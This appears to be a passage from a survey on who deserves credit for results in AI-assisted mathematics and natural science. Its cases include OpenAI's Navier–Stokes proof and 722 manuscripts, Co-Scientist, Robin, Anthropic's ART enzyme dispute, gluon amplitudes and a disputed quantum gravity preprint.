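*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) adds that OpenAI assigned separate groups of agents to all four statements in the official problem, two of which say that the flow always stays smooth. That counts a little against the idea that the company pointed every agent towards a known answer. But OpenAI's papers don't describe how the agents worked. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) cites the proof and code repository that the company released, but a finished proof and its Lean code wouldn't normally show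 what the agents had to start with. The initial instructions and the agents' early messages would be much better evidence.

### Has anyone verified it?

In July, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. OpenAI's later Navier–Stokes report is 166 pages long and includes about 230,000 lines of Lean. Lean should catch filler, so the main question is whether the formal statement matches the mathematical claim, and some mathematicians dispute that it does.

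The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it would take its time evaluating the result and assigning credit. Specialists were still verifying the result in November, according to *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026). On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted their own proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the flow can break down even without a force. When *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* appeared later that month, nobody had independently checked this second proof, and Buckmaster and Alpöge hadn't released its numerical part.

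### 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It credited all of them to "OpenAI" and named no human authors. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, so if each family answered one problem, it produced a claimed result for about 9% of them.

About half of the manuscripts were unverified at release. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that the automated checker OSVerify found mistakes in all eleven OpenAI preprints that its developers tested. The paper's author helped develop OSVerify, and a mistake may be easy to repair, so the eleven results aren't necessarily all false. But the 9% figure counts problems with a claimed solution, so the share with a correct and new solution must be lower. Aletheia's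 total fell from 212 to four as people checked its solutions in the same way.

### What selection hides

OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempts is unusual, since most reports describe only what worked. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) found 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were partly resolved, so the other 73% had apparently been resolved. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of a list of problems that its developers hadn't filtered by outcome. The two sets of problems aren't comparable, and some of the 717 dated only from 2026, but much of the difference is probably because mathematicians don't write papers about AI conversations that led nowhere.

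Selection hides how often a model succeeds, though it doesn't make a verified proof any less valid. Wood makes this point about the unit distance result, which doesn't show how many times a model had wrongly claimed a proof.

Publishing only the successes also distorts who seems to deserve the credit. Suppose 1,000 mathematicians each suggest a different method to a model and only one method works. The one published conversation would show an expert leading the model straight to the answer, and readers would not see the 999 suggestions that failed. If 1,000 people instead ask for a proof without giving a hint and one gets it, the published conversation would make the model seem able to find the proof reliably on its own. In both cases, readers need to see the failed attempts to tell skill from luck.

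Litt told Epoch AI that people are probably misreporting how much models help them, partly because the tools are new and fun to use. He also said that few of those who talk about AI speeding up science have tried to test it rigorously.

### An idea with no clear owner

Even honest and careful mathematicians may not know who supplied a key idea. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Ravi Vakil of Stanford University describes being unable to tell whether an idea had been his or the model's.

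In *The motivic class of the space of genus 0 maps*, Bryan, Elek, Vakil and two colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini and related tools to study spaces of maps into a flag variety, a space whose points are nested chains of lines, planes and larger flat spaces. They proved that these spaces of maps are equivalent to much simpler ones, in a precise sense that allows cutting spaces up and reassembling them. They credit the proof to their work with the AI tools and discuss how they used them. They wrote the paper themselves, apart from marked excerpts in an appendix.

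That record is fuller than most, but it may still not show who deserves the credit. If a model's suggestion is almost right, a mathematician who reads it may immediately see the correct version, so the idea first appears in the mathematician's message. Rerunning the model from just before that message could show whether it would have found the idea anyway, but not whether the mathematician would have found it without the model's suggestion.

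| Case | Who chose the problem | Who suggested the method | Who took the decisive step | Who checked it | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia's four new Erdős solutions | Erdős; the team used every problem listed as open | Aletheia, largely from known results | Aletheia | Mathematicians; Lean for problem 1051 | Prompts, outputs and the count of failures |
| AlphaProof Nexus's nine solutions | Mostly Erdős; the team used every problem with a Lean version | The system | The system | Lean; people checked the statements | Lean proofs and the count of failures |
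| Unit distances | Erdős; OpenAI selected it | The model, unless the prompt asked for a disproof | The model | OpenAI staff, then outside mathematicians | The proof and extracts from the reasoning |
| Jacobian conjecture | A 1939 conjecture; Alpöge announced the result | Not established | Not established | Anyone, by direct calculation; Isabelle | The map |
| Zeros of the zeta function | A staff member named the Riemann hypothesis; the model settled on a partial result | The model, by Anthropic's account | The model, by Anthropic's account | Mathematicians; Lean | Anthropic's report and the proof |
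| Navier–Stokes with a force | The Clay Institute's list; OpenAI selected it | Disputed | OpenAI's agents, with the origin of the ideas disputed | Lean; specialists still reviewing in November | The proof and code, but not the method of work |
| 722 manuscripts | About 4,000 attempted problems; who selected them is not established | The model, by OpenAI's account | The model, by OpenAI's account | About half unverified at release | The manuscripts and the approximate number of attempts |
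| Maps into flag varieties | Not established | People and AI tools together | Uncertain even to Vakil | The authors | The paper, with a discussion and excerpts |

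## Who supplied the key ideas in AI-assisted natural science?

Credit is harder to assign in natural science than in mathematics. A biologist has to test a hypothesis by experiment, and by the time the result arrives, several people and programs may have reworded the hypothesis, picked it from a list and redesigned the test. Scientists who ask a model for help also usually describe what they are working on, so their prompts can include unpublished findings.

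Success in natural science can also mean three things. A model may propose a new hypothesis, prompt a new test of an old one, or reach a result somebody already knew. Swanson's argument about fish oil was a new hypothesis, and the Albany trial tested it. A model that explained the link today would be recovering a known result.

### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It usually has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and a tail that attaches to the bacterium. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs that spread in a similar way. They make their own capsids but have no tails. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London wanted to know how these elements had reached so many species, since a phage's tail fits only certain bacteria. After years of work, the group found that cf-PICI capsids can attach to tails from different phages,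 which lets the elements enter different hosts.

Before publishing this, the group asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs come to exist across bacterial species (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Co-Scientist is a Google system in which copies of the Gemini model propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. It proposed that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails. In its own report on the test, the Penadés group says that Co-Scientist ranked this hypothesis first. If the right answer had been ranked fortieth, a biologist who already knew it would have had to pick it out, and would have deserved part of the credit.

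The test avoids the worst problem of backtests, because an unpublished answer is very unlikely to be in the training text. But the researchers revealed a lot in their question, which stated that the elements cross between species and that there was something to explain. The group had also reported in the title of a 2023 paper that these elements steal phage tails to spread in nature. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper, and that Penadés thought the system had put together pieces that were all already in print in different places.

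The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. The group had missed this seemingly short step at first because it thought an element could only take a tail from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist recovered the result, which the laboratory already knew by then, but it may have either rejected that assumption or never taken into account the reason for it.

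To measure how much was left for the system to find, researchers could give the same prompt and the 2023 paper to microbiologists who hadn't heard about the result. If half of them guessed tails from other species first, the system had only about one bit of information left to supply.

One right answer to one question is also weak evidence of how often the system is right. Gottweis and colleagues ran it on 203 research goals and found that its hypotheses got better ratings the longer it worked, but the ratings came from the system's own tournament. They also had laboratories run new tests of its proposals for leukaemia drugs and liver fibrosis targets, and some succeeded in cells. But experts took part in all of these tests, and for leukaemia they reviewed the system's predictions before anyone tested them, so the successes also reflect the experts' judgement.

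### Robin and an eye drug

The system in *Robin* (2025), from the research organisation FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. In a healthy eye, a layer of cells behind the retina clears away debris by swallowing it. Robin suggested using drugs called ROCK inhibitors to make these cells swallow more. After rounds of laboratory tests, it settled on ripasudil, which had the strongest effect of the compounds tested. Japanese doctors already prescribe ripasudil for glaucoma.

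The argument has the same structure as Swanson's: ROCK inhibitors increase the swallowing of debris, and poor clearance of debris contributes to the disease. Robin's developers acknowledge that other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors in print for wet macular degeneration, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. They claim only that Robin was the first to propose the drugs for the dry form on the basis of their effect on swallowing.

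That claim is narrow but meaningful, because the wet form involves a different process and a different reason for using the drug. Like any claim to be first, it is hard to prove. A specialist who had read about ROCK inhibitors for the wet form would have had an obvious reason to consider them for the dry form. Robin's developers describe its hypotheses as a synthesis of insights already in the literature.

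Robin automated much of the work, but not all of it:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the disease | People |
| Searching the literature | Two agents, Crow and Falcon |
| Proposing the mechanism and the drugs | Robin |
| Planning the experiments | Robin |
| Carrying them out | People |
| Analysing the data | An agent called Finch, with prompts written by experts |
| Proposing the next experiment | Robin |

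The developers write that Finch relies heavily on those expert prompts to give reliable results. A prompt on how to read one kind of measurement gives general help, but a prompt written after an expert has seen a particular dataset could steer the conclusion. Publishing the prompts with their dates would show which kind Finch was given.

Clinical Laboratory International reports that *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, with a commentary by Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who saw a cycle of discovery "with AI involved in every step" in Robin and Co-Scientist. Robin used the results of one round of experiments to help choose the next, so the experiments supplied information that was in neither the model nor the literature. The work on ripasudil therefore produced a new hypothesis, subject to the qualification about the wet form, and a first test of it, though only in cells.

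### The enzyme that two groups found

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had told Claude agents to search a database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In some phages, an agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA sequences next to the gene for one of these enzymes, along with a second gene for a protein of unknown function. Anthropic named the combination ART. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, which led to a gene-editing tool, but nobody knows what ART does.

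The search involved 949 agent sessions over 21.5 hours, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). The agents collected more than 200,000 of the enzymes, picked out about 3,500 systems, and wrote reports on 20. Narrowing 200,000 candidates to 20 takes about 13 bits of information. Choosing one of the 20 reports takes at most about 4 more, and less if the agents had already marked a favourite. So if the prompt was as general as Anthropic says, the agents did most of the selecting.

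Some of ART had already been published. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill that described the enzyme and a non-coding region beside it. Anthropic claims to be the first to notice the repeats and the partner gene and to recognise that the parts belong together.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist who had just finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that this was not new either. He told Zimmer, for the New York Times report *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that he and his colleagues had known about the repeats for more than a year before the announcement. They called the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had published nothing on them, but Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and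 of a paper with Claude. He also noticed that Anthropic's agents had used the same 2022 dataset on phage RNA that his group had analysed a year earlier.

Zimmer's newspaper reviewed messages and figures that seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in Mestre's research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he and others in the field had known about the systems for years. This makes it very likely that Mestre's group found them first, but it doesn't show that Claude got them from Mestre.

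Anthropic denies that it did. The company said it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and had not given its biology team access to them. Mestre doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work, and says he can't demonstrate that it did, in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries CNN's reporting. He thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

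Anthropic's account is weakest on how much the scientists directed the agents. Zimmer reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases but did not describe the exact prompts. The agents would learn very little from ordinary examples, but if the enzymes had unusual RNA genes beside them, the agents would know where to look. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Such experts could easily put useful knowledge into a short prompt without meaning to.

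Anthropic has better evidence that Claude noticed the repeats. In the company's own paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude reading the raw DNA and recognising the repeats. They also tested seven Claude models on the same sequences. According to Infobae, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt. When the DNA was in files and the models had analysis tools, the rate fell as low as 32% for one model, often because the model never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats.

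That drop is an example of the elicitation gap, and of a harness hiding an ability. The test also makes Mestre's drafts less necessary as an explanation, since a model that can spot a repeated pattern in the DNA it is given doesn't need to have read about it. But the test starts with the right piece of DNA, so the model doesn't have to choose among 200,000. In the same week, researchers including some from Stanford posted work that used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, so two groups can evidently find such patterns separately.

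The public evidence makes it plausible that the agents noticed the finding independently, but it doesn't prove that they chose the direction of the search themselves. An outside auditor could learn more from three records: the full prompts, including the five examples; the logs of all 949 sessions, which would show whether the agents went straight to these phages; and the training data, which the auditor could search for passages from Mestre's drafts. Another easy test is to check whether a Claude model from before the dispute connects the nickname "jumbotrons" with phage enzymes. If it does, that would point to a leak, provided the name had not appeared in public. If it doesn't, that proves little, because a model can learn an idea without learning its name.

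Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first described the repeats to Claude. If that model found ART from the same prompt, the drafts weren't needed. A failure wouldn't show that they were, because the model might simply be weaker.

ART's function is still unknown. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* explains that the 2022 data and Anthropic's tests in *E. coli* show that the repeats produce short RNA molecules. Nobody has shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those molecules, and the hypothesis that they direct the enzyme remains untested. ART had not been publicly described before, but another group says it already knew about it.

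### A formula for gluons

Gluons are the particles that hold quarks together. To predict what happens when they collide, physicists calculate an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on how it spins relative to its motion. According to textbooks, at the simplest level of calculation, the amplitude is zero if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus, except when there are only three gluons.

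*The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) sets out the usual argument that the amplitudes vanish. The calculation produces the amplitude as an expression multiplied by the square of the last particle's momentum, which is zero for a massless particle. The argument fails if the expression becomes infinite at the same point, which can happen in a special arrangement called the half-collinear regime. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (February 2026) showed that the amplitudes don't vanish there.

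According to OpenAI's announcement, the physicists calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got long, complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI system then proved it in about 12 hours. The physicists, some of whom worked for OpenAI, checked the formula against a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones.

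A later paper on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, shows how much a good formula can simplify. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the general expression for five particles has 44 terms. In one special region it reduces to

([21] + [31] + [41]) × ([32] + [42]) × [43]

where each bracket is a number calculated from the momenta of two particles. Anyone can check such a formula by putting in numbers, but the 44 terms give little hint that it exists.

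The physicists saw that an amplitude everyone took to be zero might not be, and the model found the formula. The physicists supplied the key idea if the goal was to correct the textbooks, but the model did if the goal was a formula for any number of particles. The worked examples were also a strong hint, because they gave the model the data and a place to look for a pattern. A replay could test whether GPT-5.2 Pro calculates the small cases itself when given only the definition of the amplitude.

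The result is new, and confirming it required no experiment. No collider could test it directly, because the half-collinear arrangement requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. The formula follows from a theory that physicists already accept, so this case is closer to the unit distance proof than to Robin.

### A theory of quantum gravity that may not be one

On 25 November 2026, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI, posted a preprint proposing a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics. He signed it with his Stanford affiliation. He wrote that he had worked closely with GPT-6 Astra on it for months, using about 400 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). OpenAI supplied the computing power.

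Standard attempts to treat gravity as a quantum force produce infinities that physicists can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts with a causal diamond, the region between the light spreading out from one event and the light converging on a later one. He first uses non-quantum physics to solve the equations that restrict gravity on the edge of this region, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), a Russian news report, this gives a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, and the usual infinity returns only when one expands the answer in powers of the gravitational constant.

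The preprint also derives several known results. One is the Bekenstein–Hawking formula, in which a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area in suitable units. Another is a small correction to that formula, which matches one Ashoke Sen had derived by a different method, as РБК-Україна's *400 млн токенів GPT-6* notes. At low energies, the theory is supposed to reproduce Einstein's equations.

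Any correct theory would have to pass these tests, but passing them is weak evidence here because both Chandrasekaran and Astra knew the answers in advance. Someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting an argument until it reaches it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), published a few days before the preprint, draws the same distinction between explaining known results and predicting new ones for general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for a known oddity in Mercury's orbit without any adjustment, but physicists still wanted a successful prediction. The 1919 eclipse provided it by showing that starlight bent by the amount he had calculated.

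The paper quickly drew criticism. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that it does not come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. He had also asked Claude to review the paper, and Claude listed more than ten problems. Peter Woit of Columbia University called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt for OpenAI. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer said it contains no testable hypothesis and overlaps with published ideas.

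The most specific objection concerns a basic requirement of general relativity, that the laws of physics can't depend on the choice of coordinates. According to a critique described in the Russian report, the preprint takes this requirement as an axiom and never proves that a consistent theory satisfying all its axioms exists. If none does, the finite amplitudes aren't predictions of anything. The critique's other point is that solving the equations first in a different way might lead to a different quantum theory.

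The preprint concedes some of this. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* reports that the preprint covers only empty space, that a footnote calls one step about the quantum states heuristic, and that the work offers nothing measurable for now. The last of these largely concedes Farmer's first point. Xataka also mentions that Oppenheim defends a rival theory, which is a reason to give his arguments more weight than his verdict. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was milder, and stressed that the paper contains work that would once have taken years.

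It is unclear who supplied the ideas. In an October talk about a different project, reported in Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), Chandrasekaran said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while agents develop calculations, explore alternatives and review arguments. If he worked the same way here, the approach was his and much of the derivation was Astra's. The critics mostly attack the assumptions, which would also have been his.

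The record of the work would be hard to use even if he released all of it. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 400 million tokens is about 300 million words, which would take one person about 20,000 hours to read. Much of that is probably the same text counted again each time the model reread it, but an auditor would still need a searchable log and a short list of turning points.

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist on a visiting position at OpenAI, gave something closer to such a list in October for a paper on how to define certain particles on a grid of points. Woit quotes it in his blog post *AI and Chiral Fermions*. Craig proposed the strategy, which extends a 1998 result by Martin Lüscher. It then went through several rounds of revision with Astra and outside experts, and Astra led the final proof. This is still only Craig's summary, but it identifies which messages a reader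 would need to see to check it.

### What a laboratory adds to the problem

| Case | What was new | What someone already knew | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Nothing, to the laboratory that asked | The answer, unpublished; the theft of tails, in print since 2023 | Guesses from outside microbiologists given the same prompt and papers |
| Robin | ROCK inhibitors for the dry form, by the developers' claim, and the cell tests | ROCK inhibitors for the wet form | The full list of proposals, who rejected which, and Finch's prompts |
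| ART | The first public description of the repeats and partner gene | The enzyme, in print since 2021; the whole system, by Mestre's account | The prompts, the session logs and a search of the training data |
| Gluons | The non-zero amplitudes, the formula and its proof | The underlying theory | A run without the physicists' worked examples |
| Quantum gravity | A proposed construction, with its correctness in dispute | The entropy formula, Sen's correction and Einstein's equations | Expert agreement on whether it works, then a log of the turning points |

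The same kinds of dispute occur in pure mathematics. Buckmaster's complaint about Navier–Stokes closely resembles Mestre's, because both had used a company's model while working on a problem that the company then claimed to have solved. A proof checker could settle whether a proof was correct, but not who deserved credit for it.

Replays are harder to grade in natural science than in mathematics. If a mathematics model ran 29 times without the expert's messages and produced 29 different proofs, a computer could check them all within hours in fields that Lean covers well. If Robin ran 29 times without its developers' help, it might propose 29 different drugs. Finding out whether it had done as well as before would take up to 29 sets of experiments, and a drug that did nothing in one kind of cell might still work in patients. The Penadés group could grade Co-Scientist's answer at once only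 because it had already spent years on the experiments.

People therefore keep more of the judgement in biology than in mathematics, even when agents do the searching. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the agents' choice of what was interesting in the ART search was a real change, but he told CNN that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge". A laboratory that can test only one report out of 20 has to decide which, and the published result won't show if it chose wrongly. Mathematicians with enough patience can check every answer a model gives them, as Feng and colleagues did with Aletheia's 212, but a biologist with 212 plausible drugs would have to discard most of them untested.
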